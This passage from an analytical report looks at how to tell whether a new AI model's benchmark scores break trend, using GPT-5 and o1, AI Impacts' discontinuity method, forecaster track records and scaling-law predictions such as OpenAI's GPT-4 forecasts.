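GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4, but o3-pro had already made 21.3 points of that gain by June 2025. GPT-5 added only 2.5 points to o3-pro's score because it came out 58 days later. That is a rate of nearly 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year typical of reasoning models.

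The reasoning line includes GPT-5, which pulls the line towards its score. A line through only the five earlier reasoning records gives 150.5 for 7 August, so GPT-5 is still within half a point of the forecast. But the 90% prediction interval runs from about 146.5 to 154.5, so a model slightly weaker than o3-pro would also have been on trend. With five points, the test could have detected only a very large departure from the trend.

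A separate forecast supports the same reading. Before the release, Wildeford predicted that METR would measure a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes.

Much of the press was disappointed. Obsolete recounts that New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and that the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Krietzberg (2025) quotes John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, who said the model would be better but would fall short of people's hopes, "given that it's the big version number". Licato thought GPT-4.2 would have been a fairer name. Wildeford would have given the name GPT-5 to o1, and the complaint might then have been very different, even though the models were the same.

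Obsolete's explanation is that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, whereas people remember GPT-4 by comparison with much older models. The o3 demonstration had also raised people's hopes. OpenAI's first reasoning models had scored about 137 in September 2024. If o3 was already at 147 that December, a line through those two points reaches about 171 by August 2025. Few people will have calculated this, but Wildeford recalls that the demonstration led some to expect extremely fast progress in 2025. GPT-5 was strong evidence against that expectation.

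Epoch AI compared whole generations instead and found large benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It chose well-known benchmarks that the older model in each pair found hard, which favours large gains. When Obsolete asked the New Scientist writer for evidence of a slowdown, the writer pointed to benchmarks near their ceilings. On the programming test HumanEval, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. The second gain is smaller in percentage points, but it cut the failure rate from 33% to 6.6%.

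Time horizons have no such ceiling. They grew 36-fold in the 34 months to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the 29 months to GPT-5, doubling every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second.

On these figures, GPT-5 was a major advance over GPT-4 but not a trend break. People who expected it to improve on the model they had used the day before by as much as GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor had reason to be disappointed, but their disappointment is weak evidence about the rate of progress. Obsolete describes how the mistaken idea that GPT-5 had failed spread in Washington, where the White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote two days after the release that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

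### Forecasters' expectations as a baseline

A new model's expected score can come from a trend line or from forecasts people made in advance. In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for the end of June in each of the next four years. The best score at the time on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were outside their 90% ranges. The forecasters came close on a video benchmark and slightly overestimated progress on a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate tampering.

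The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much more accurate without understanding the field any better. Experienced forecasters had not expected it either. One well-regarded group had put a score of 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, four years later.

Forecasts were more accurate a year later. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. AI specialists came next, then "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records), and the original contest's forecasters came last. In their first round, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%, apparently because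 many had missed the news that a model had just reached 50%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a larger group of 421 people on their predictions for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
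| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Later respondents had more information, because the o3 demonstration raised the best scores on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and on FrontierMath to 24% while the survey was open. Ajeya Cotra, the lead author of METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss, finished third despite answering a week before the demonstration and overestimating every benchmark except FrontierMath, according to Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra publishes forecasts. The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated progress. It forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

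In 2026, forecasts were too low again. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because progress might have sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra thought more than 100 hours was more likely. Nobody can score this forecast strictly because it lies beyond the range that METR's older tasks can measure reliably.

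In August, in *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra reviewed ten forecasts about whether AI could do particular things by the end of the year. AI had already finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra's personal estimate was that milestones overall were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and video roughly on schedule. Cotra notes that tasks that are easy to specify, as these were, also tend to be easier for AI.

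Human forecasts are the better baseline when there are too few earlier results to fit a trend, as with MATH, which was a new dataset in 2021. Forecasters can also use news that is not yet in the data, as some did when they raised their FrontierMath forecasts after the o3 demonstration. And they can allow for a benchmark's maximum score, which a straight-line extrapolation would eventually exceed.

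Forecasters often do worse when they ignore a good trend line. The reasons some gave for their low Cybench predictions show that they had not extended the existing trend and thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. When people do follow the line, their forecast adds little to it. In January, Cotra predicted an ECI of 169 for the end of 2026. The index was then at 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, which gives almost exactly 169. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that Epoch changed its statistical method on 4 November, so anyone who checks the prediction in December will have to decide which version of the index to use.

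A forecast also depends on who was asked. Respondents to the 2025 survey came mainly from an AI newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A model that surprised this group would have surprised almost everyone, and even a model the group expected might astonish the public. Some forecasters have inside knowledge, and one participant in two forecasting contests skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

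A forecast can serve as a baseline only if it gives a number before the model comes out. Wildeford gave a range for GPT-5, and METR's measurement could have landed outside it. Licato had hoped for hardware integration or better video processing, an expectation that no benchmark score could have met or missed.

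## Expressing a jump in years of earlier progress

In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, about eight points above the trend line for non-reasoning models. Dividing that gap by the earlier yearly rate of improvement converts it into years of earlier progress, which are easier to judge than points and can be compared across measures. AI Impacts used this conversion to study abrupt progress in technologies from bridges to explosives, partly to learn whether AI is likely to advance abruptly too.

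### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* compares each new record with what the past trend implied for that date:

years ahead = (new value − extrapolated value) / earlier yearly rate

The extrapolated value is the previous record plus the earlier rate times the years since that record. Suppose the previous record was 600 units five years ago and progress had been two units a year. The extrapolated value is then 610. A new record of 800 is 190 units above that, or 95 years of progress at the old rate. Catching up to the trend doesn't count as a jump, so if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in a day, the jump is zero.

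AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress and large if it equals at least a hundred. It requires at least two earlier data points, and calculates the earlier rate of progress as the average between the first and last points of the stretch its researchers think represents the recent trend. They treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. A trend that doesn't curve upward usually counts as linear, and they lean towards exponential in ambiguous cases.

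The choice between an exponential and a linear trend can decide whether a result counts as a jump. Suppose a record rises from 100 to 200 in two years, to 400 in another two, and to 1,600 one year after that. On an exponential trend that doubles every two years, going from 400 to 1,600 takes four years, so the new record is three years ahead. On a linear trend, which averages 75 a year, the same gain takes 16 years, so the record is 15 years ahead and past the ten-year threshold.

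### What the investigation found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit weight of explosive, though they were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar.

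These counts overstate how often technology jumps, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They also measured many of the jumps against trends too irregular to extrapolate confidently. Of the 88 jumps of ten years or more, they judged only 20 "robust", meaning the new point clearly departed from a well-established trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both robust and large, and on average about one new data point in seventy was such a jump.

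Grace (2020), a post by one of the investigation's primary authors, reports that 15 of the trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, jumped by 140 years' worth of progress in 1987, and its rate of increase went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump by a frontier model is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, which may matter more than the size of the jump.

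Two of the cases were AI systems, and neither was as much as ten years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* looks at the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label images. AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled 16.4% of them, while every other team mislabelled at least 25%. That put AlexNet three years ahead of trend on the raw error rate, four years ahead on the logarithm of the error rate and six years ahead on its reciprocal. The competition was only two years old, so there was too little data to tell which of the three scales gave a straight line.

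In computer chess, the best program's rating rose so regularly between 1984 and 2018 that a jump in 2008, equal to four years of earlier progress, stands out. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, part of that jump probably came from the rating organisation's move to faster computers. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives what appears to be the same jump as a bit over five years and dates it to 2007. The two estimates differ by about a year even though they come from one organisation and concern one of the smoothest records in the collection, which is a fair indication of how much precision to expect.

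### A worked example with o1

In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the trend line for non-reasoning models rises 6.4 points a year and was at 134.3 on the day OpenAI released the full version of o1.

(142.7 − 134.3) / 6.4 ≈ 1.3 years

The upper limit of the 90% prediction interval for that date was 139.2, so o1 was also well outside the range that ordinary scatter would explain. The smaller o1-mini, released three months earlier, scored 136.6 when the trend line was at 132.6. That put it 0.6 years ahead of the trend but still inside the prediction interval, which had an upper limit of 137.7 at that point.

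This calculation uses information that nobody had at the time, because two of the ten models behind the line came out after o1 and five came out after o1-mini. Epoch AI publishes every model's score, so anyone can refit the line to earlier models only. A least-squares line through the eight non-reasoning records that preceded o1 rises 5.4 points a year and reaches 133.3 on o1's release date, which puts o1 about 1.7 years ahead. Only five such records preceded o1-mini. A line through them rises 2.3 points a year and puts o1-mini 3.2 years ahead.

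The table adds two more versions. One leaves GPT-4, an outlier, out of Epoch AI's line. The other follows AI Impacts' own method, putting all earlier record-setting models in one series and calculating the rate from the first and last.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-mini, years ahead | o1, years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's non-reasoning line | 6.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| The same line without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
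| Non-reasoning records before each model | 2.3 (o1-mini), 5.4 (o1) | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| AI Impacts' recipe | 3.0 (o1-mini), 7.0 (o1) | 2.0 | 0.6 |

AI Impacts' recipe gives o1 a low figure because it starts from the previous record, which was o1-mini. It counts only the six points o1 added in three months, and it compares them with a rate of earlier progress that o1-mini's jump had already raised. This is reasonable for measuring what o1 added to the frontier, but it is a poor measure of how far the first reasoning models together departed from what came before.

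### Where the number of years misleads

In the third row of the table, o1-mini is much further ahead than o1, although o1 scored six points higher. This is because each jump is divided by the fitted rate of earlier progress. Progress was slow in the 15 months before o1-mini's nearest predecessor, and three non-reasoning records in the autumn of 2024 then more than doubled the fitted rate. A slow earlier trend makes any gain look like many years of progress. The most extreme case in AI Impacts' collection is the Eiffel Tower, which was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, a record that had barely moved since the pyramids. Measured against the tallest structures still standing at the time, it was 54 years ahead.

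A short record also makes the rate uncertain. With five data points, the 90% interval for the rate before o1-mini runs from slightly below zero to about 5.1 points a year. As the rate approaches zero, the number of years grows without limit, so the estimate of 3.2 years is close to meaningless. The eight records before o1 give a more useful interval because it stays above zero, running from 2.6 to 8.1 points a year. Varying the slope within those limits puts o1 anywhere from 0.9 to 4.2 years ahead. The uncertainty in o1's own score matters much less. On Epoch AI's line, the score's 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7 puts o1 between 1.0 and 1.5 years ahead.

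AI Impacts' thresholds also don't suit a field that moves this fast. At 6.4 points a year, ten years of progress is 64 ECI points, so o1 would have needed a score of about 198 to count as even a moderate jump. The highest score in the data nearly two years later is 162.5. Similarly, at METR's long-run rate of one doubling in time horizon every 196 days, ten years is more than 18 doublings, so a model ten years ahead of a one-hour trend would have a horizon of about 400,000 hours, or 200 years of full-time work. The absence of ten-year jumps in language models is very weak evidence that their progress is smooth. A jump of one or two years in language models could easily matter more to a planner than a hundred-year jump in bridge spans.

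### Months ahead and standard errors

Another way to express a jump is to find the date on which the old trend would have reached the new score. If extended, Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models reaches o1's score in April 2026, almost 16 months after o1's release. On a straight line, this is the same calculation as before in a different unit. On a curve, the two methods can give very different answers because the future rate differs from the past one. The SS Great Eastern, a British ship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Grace points out that the hyperbola reaches infinite ship size about that many years later, so no ship could have been much further ahead of it.

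Measuring a jump in months ahead of trend is most useful when the newer trend is already established. On Epoch AI's faster line for reasoning models, o1 was 1.4 months ahead. Because that line was fitted partly to o1, the figure shows that o1 was typical of the models that followed, but not whether it departed from earlier models. Whether reasoning models also changed the slope is a separate question, but an analyst who switches to the faster line without saying so will hide o1's jump.

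Another way to measure a jump is to see how long other models take to catch up. The first non-reasoning model to beat o1-mini was GPT-4.5, five and a half months later, which is not far from the 0.6 years on Epoch AI's line. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranks o1's lead at the top of the index, a little over three months, as the second longest, after GPT-4's. This method needs no slope, but it can't be used on release day, and the result depends on when rivals release their models. It also can't measure o1's lead over non-reasoning models, because none up to and including GPT-4.5 matched its score, and Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model.

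Expressing the gap in standard errors instead shows how hard it would be to explain as scatter. The ten models on Epoch AI's non-reasoning line scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. Adding the uncertainty in the line gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for a new model in December 2024, so o1's gap of 8.4 points is 3.8 standard errors. The gap for o1-mini is 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline.

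In a very regular series such as the chess ratings, a small advance can be many standard errors from the line. Standard errors and years of progress can even move in opposite directions. Without GPT-4, o1's lead falls from 1.3 years to 0.7, but its distance from the line rises from 3.8 standard errors to about 15, because GPT-4 caused most of the scatter. The figure of 15 isn't credible, since the scores are less certain than their closeness to the line suggests. The remaining nine models lie within about half a point of their line on average, but the 90% interval for GPT-4o alone runs from 124.2 to 130.7.

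### Which figure to report

An analyst should first give the gap in the measure's own units, so that readers who prefer another baseline can divide by a different rate. The analyst should then give the gap in years of progress, along with the rate and its uncertainty, because planners need to know the lead time. A prediction interval serves the same purpose as the standard errors and is easier to read. The trend should be fitted only to models released before the one under test. Later models can't have shaped expectations for that model, and in this case including them made the earlier trend steeper and the jump smaller.

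o1 scored 9.3 points above the line through the eight earlier non-reasoning records. At 5.4 points a year, that is about 1.7 years of progress, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 4.2 years. Its score was also clearly above the 90% prediction interval from those records, which ends at 137.9.

o1-mini's jump is better reported in points than in years. The model scored 7.4 points above the line through the five earlier records and above the 132.8 upper limit of their prediction interval, but that interval ignores errors of several points in the scores. The yearly rate of earlier progress could be zero, so dividing 7.4 by it would give a falsely precise number of years.

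## Predicting a new model's loss and scores before it is released

Every estimate of o1's jump depends on choices that an analyst can make after seeing the model's score. A forecast written before the model exists removes that freedom, so it is the strictest test of whether a release is surprising. Steinhardt's forecasters and Wildeford worked from published scores and their own judgement. The companies that train the models can also train small versions cheaply and calculate from them how the large one should perform.

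### Extending a scaling law from small models

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as its developer adds parameters, training data or compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that language models follow such laws closely. For compute, the basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−α)

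Here *L*(*C*) is the loss after *C* training operations, *L*∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and *A* and α are positive constants that the developer estimates from test runs. The excess loss (the part above the floor) shrinks by the same percentage every time compute rises tenfold. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes this relationship as a straight line on logarithmic axes. For language models α is usually small, so a huge increase in compute lowers the loss only modestly.

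Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and measures losses of 1.50, 1.30 and 1.14. The loss fell by 0.20 and then by 0.16, which is 80% as much. Under a power law, each further tenfold increase in compute also brings 80% of the previous gain. The remaining gains therefore add up to 0.16 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.64, so the loss approaches a floor of 1.14 − 0.64 = 0.50. The table continues the series, with forecasts starting in the fourth column of figures.

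| Compute (smallest run = 1) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Under this law, a model with 10,000 times the compute of the largest test run should reach a loss of about 0.76. If it reaches 0.72 instead, the developer can express the gap in compute, much as an analyst expresses a jump in years of progress. A loss of 0.72 should have taken about six times as much compute as the model used.

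The forecast is very sensitive to small errors in the test runs. If the middle run had come out at 1.305 instead of 1.300, the same arithmetic would put the floor at 0.23 and the forecast at 0.70. An error of 0.005 in one small run would move the forecast about as far as a tenfold change in compute does. More data helps a lot. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling* (2024) used 485 published models to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws. It also looked at fitting the laws to snapshots saved during training as well as to finished models, which gives many more data points per run.

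Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting* that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a scaling study's conclusions. A scaling law also normally covers only one recipe, because researchers usually hold the architecture and training data constant when they fit it, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out. A developer who finds a better recipe partway through development moves to a different curve, and the resulting model's loss can be far below what the old curve predicts.

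### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI needed reliable forecasts for GPT-4 because the model was too expensive to train repeatedly while adjusting the settings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted a power law with a floor to their losses and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss almost exactly matched the forecast.

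Few people outside a laboratory care about the loss on a body of code, so OpenAI also forecast scores on HumanEval, where the model has to write short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that, averaged over problems, the negative logarithm of the pass rate roughly follows a power law with no floor:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × *C*^(−*k*)

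The α and *k* here are new constants. With natural logarithms, and treating all problems as equally hard, a left-hand side of 1 corresponds to a pass rate of 37%, 0.5 to 61% and 0.25 to 78%, so each further halving raises the pass rate by less.

The method fails when small models almost never solve a problem, because nobody can measure a pass rate that close to zero. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to show, was very accurate. The other five forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest problems.

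OpenAI's example of a task where extrapolation failed is Hindsight Neglect, from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The task asks whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, and models tend to be misled by how the bet turned out. Accuracy had been falling as models grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

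These forecasts extrapolated impressively far, but they were for quantities that are easier to predict. Loss changes smoothly, and the HumanEval forecasts left out the problems on which a sudden new ability would have shown up. Outsiders could neither make the forecasts themselves nor check them beforehand, because OpenAI published them together with the results and gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. GPT-4 could also match OpenAI's scaling law and still be ahead of the trend among released models. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts for various abilities before starting large training runs, and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field.

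### From compute to benchmark scores

Because benchmark scores have limits, researchers usually relate them to compute with an S-shaped curve rather than a power law or a straight line:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *a* + *b* × ln *C*

This is the ECI's formula with the logarithm of compute in place of capability. Suppose a family of models scores 10% after 10²² FLOP and 20% after 10²³. The odds of success have risen by a factor of 2.25, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4. The curve multiplies the odds by 2.25 again for each further tenfold increase in compute, giving 36% at 10²⁴, 56% at 10²⁵ and 74% at 10²⁶. If the second model had scored 22% by luck, the forecasts would be 42%, 65% and 82%. The two-point error at 10²³ grows to about nine points at 10²⁵.

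Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, measured the errors of such forecasts using data from eleven model architectures, covering a 100,000-fold range of compute. When Owen extrapolated to ten times as much compute, forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard (a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks) missed by 6 percentage points on average. Forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks missed by 18 points on average, which was still better than chance.

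An average over many tasks is easier to forecast than a single task's score because errors partly cancel when some tasks improve earlier than expected and others later. Beating a compute-based forecast by 15 points is therefore unremarkable on one task, but on an average of many tasks it would be more than twice the usual error. Headlines at a release tend to feature the single tasks with the largest gains, which are the least reliable evidence of a break in the trend.

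Errors also grow with the distance of the extrapolation, as they did in the example with the lucky 22%. OpenAI extrapolated a thousandfold for GPT-4 and Owen only tenfold, but OpenAI controlled the recipe of every model in the fit and could choose problems that extrapolate well. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined existing data on forecasts of task performance and reached the conclusion in its title. Some earlier studies had found clean straight lines after a simple transformation of the score, while others had found sudden gains or tasks on which models get worse with scale.

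### Forecasting hard tasks from easier ones

A fit to compute also assumes that all developers get the same performance from the same amount of compute. Owen combined models from different developers, although some get much more out of their compute than others. Fitting each developer's models separately avoids this but leaves only three to five models per fit. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to use many developers' models together without training any themselves.

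They began with the scores of 77 base models on eight common benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The models belong to 21 families. A family is a set of models built with the same recipe at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

They applied principal component analysis to this table. The method finds the weighted combination of the eight scores that varies most from model to model, then further combinations that each capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%, so three numbers describe a model almost as well as eight. The first component is roughly an average of all the scores, which makes it a measure of general ability. The second emphasises mathematics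 and programming, and the third mainly programming.

The team then related these components to compute, estimating compute for each model as six operations per parameter per token. Within a family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and compute explained more than 90% of the variation. The lines differed from family to family. In symbols, for a model in family *f*,

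*S* ≈ θ_*f* × log *C* + ν_*f*

where *S* is the model's position on the components, and θ_*f* and ν_*f* describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability.

The last step fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on a harder task from *S*, using models from all the families at once. Compute is no longer an input.

Suppose, as an invented example, that general ability *S* is 1 for a family's 10²² FLOP model and 2 for its 10²³ FLOP model, and that across all families the log-odds of success on a hard task are 1.5 × *S* − 5. The two models then score 3% and 12%. The family's line puts the 10²⁴ FLOP model at *S* = 3, which gives 38%, and the 10²⁵ FLOP model at *S* = 4, which gives 73%. Two scores near the bottom of a curve are weak evidence of how steeply it will rise, but models from more efficient families have already reached the steep part, so their scores show how steep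 it is. Someone with only this family's data might see the rise as an emergent ability.

To test the approach, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and forecast the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts were accurate even when the fitted models performed poorly, and much more accurate than forecasts based on compute. For the arithmetic tasks, the team cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the small models were already near perfect. They also removed a set of school mathematics problems from the eight benchmarks so that the forecasts would not rely on a similar test.

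The team also forecast scores on two collections of agent tasks, which require a model to take many actions in sequence. They held out the top tenth of models, including GPT-4, and could predict GPT-4's performance from the weaker models' ordinary benchmark scores. They could not have used compute for this forecast because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute.

Testing a method on held-out strong models that already exist gives weaker evidence than forecasting models that don't exist yet, because the researchers could have adjusted the method until it worked. Ruan and colleagues therefore published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newly collected models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, the largest of that series. The curves also extrapolated accurately to these models.

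However, the method's most accurate forecasts need the new model's scores on the ordinary benchmarks, as the team made explicit in a July 2024 revision. Such a forecast can show whether a release is better at agent tasks than its other scores predict, but not whether the model as a whole is ahead of trend, because a general leap would raise both the ordinary scores and the forecast. Forecasting a model that nobody has tested also requires the family line, and therefore the model's compute. Ruan and colleagues tested only simple ways of using models, such as showing them a few worked examples or asking them to reason step by step. They also caution that benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, and that models within a family may differ in efficiency.

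### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Since then, much of developers' progress has come from training after pretraining and from letting models reason for longer, neither of which is counted in pretraining compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, yet the last scored ten points above the first on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Using a hundred times more compute per answer typically raises a reasoning model's score on a hard mathematics test from about 20% to about 80%, so a forecast that ignores compute per answer can be off by about 60 percentage points.

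Meanwhile, developers of closed models, whose parameters are not public, have mostly stopped disclosing compute. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR time horizon. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, so there is little data for forecasting time horizons from compute.

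Outsiders fill the gaps with estimates, some of which were probably far too high. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company needs to train Claude models. Both co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws. The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates models' compute from public clues, replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. He had put the pretraining of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and now thinks several of them were probably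 below 10²⁶, which would make his old figure at least three times too high for those models.

If every compute estimate were too high by the same factor, forecasts would be almost as accurate, because the whole curve would shift sideways and the next model's compute would be overstated by the same factor. Forecasts get worse when the error varies between companies or grows over time. In the worked example, a model with a loss of 0.76 is exactly on the curve if it used a million units of compute. If it actually used a third of that, the curve gives a loss of 0.79, so the model beat the trend by 0.03, but the wrong estimate hid this. Overestimating the newest models' compute therefore makes progress look more like ordinary scaling than it is.

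Recipes have also improved a great deal. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports on small models that combined one year's published model design with another year's public training data, for the years 2019 to 2025. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44. A 2025 model would therefore score about as well as a scaling law fitted to the 2019 recipe predicts for a model with 44 times its compute. But these models used no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large ones.

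The compute used in one training run could stop distinguishing frontier models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its models' scores would then rise with almost no increase in compute per run, so no curve based on that compute could forecast them. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning would still use a great deal of compute, but the total for one run would no longer show how much.

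### Forecasts that allow for later training or do without compute

One way to deal with later training is to forecast the best score reachable with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the score of a particular model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an S-shaped upper boundary to the scores of many fully trained models on six benchmarks, including GPQA and the hardest MATH problems. On models outside the fitted data, the boundary had a calibration error of 2.2%, against 3.6% for a baseline that ignored compute. Calibration error measures how closely the share of models below the boundary matched the intended share, not how far a forecast of one model's score would be from the actual score. The modest improvement over the baseline suggests that knowing compute helps this kind of forecast only a little. The method also needs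 a compute figure, which is usually a guess for a closed frontier model.

Forecasting from the release date needs no such guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale, as the ECI does, and extrapolates the trend in record-setting models. Ability on that scale rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and 0.55 is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Over two years, uncertainty in the rate alone gives a forecast range of 0.90 to 1.34 units, and the width of that range is most of a year's progress. The paper also tests a forecast with a cutoff in October 2024, and every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. A trend over time stays accurate through such a change of method only if the new method continues the old rate of progress. This limitation is useful for testing a new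 model, because the forecast doesn't depend on how the developer built it.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had language models predict benchmark scores from written descriptions. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with an average error of 14.8 percentage points on 1,523 results from 2025 and 14.7 on 767 results from the two years before. The similar figures suggest that it was not simply recalling published scores. The error is not far below the 18 points that Owen found for single tasks, though the two tests are not directly comparable. The models predicted which of two results would be higher more reliably than they predicted the scores themselves. These comparisons might help a researcher choose which benchmarks to run, but spotting a trend break depends on the size of the gap, and an error of 15 points would obscure the improvement that most new models make on a benchmark.

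## Testing statistically whether a trend has changed

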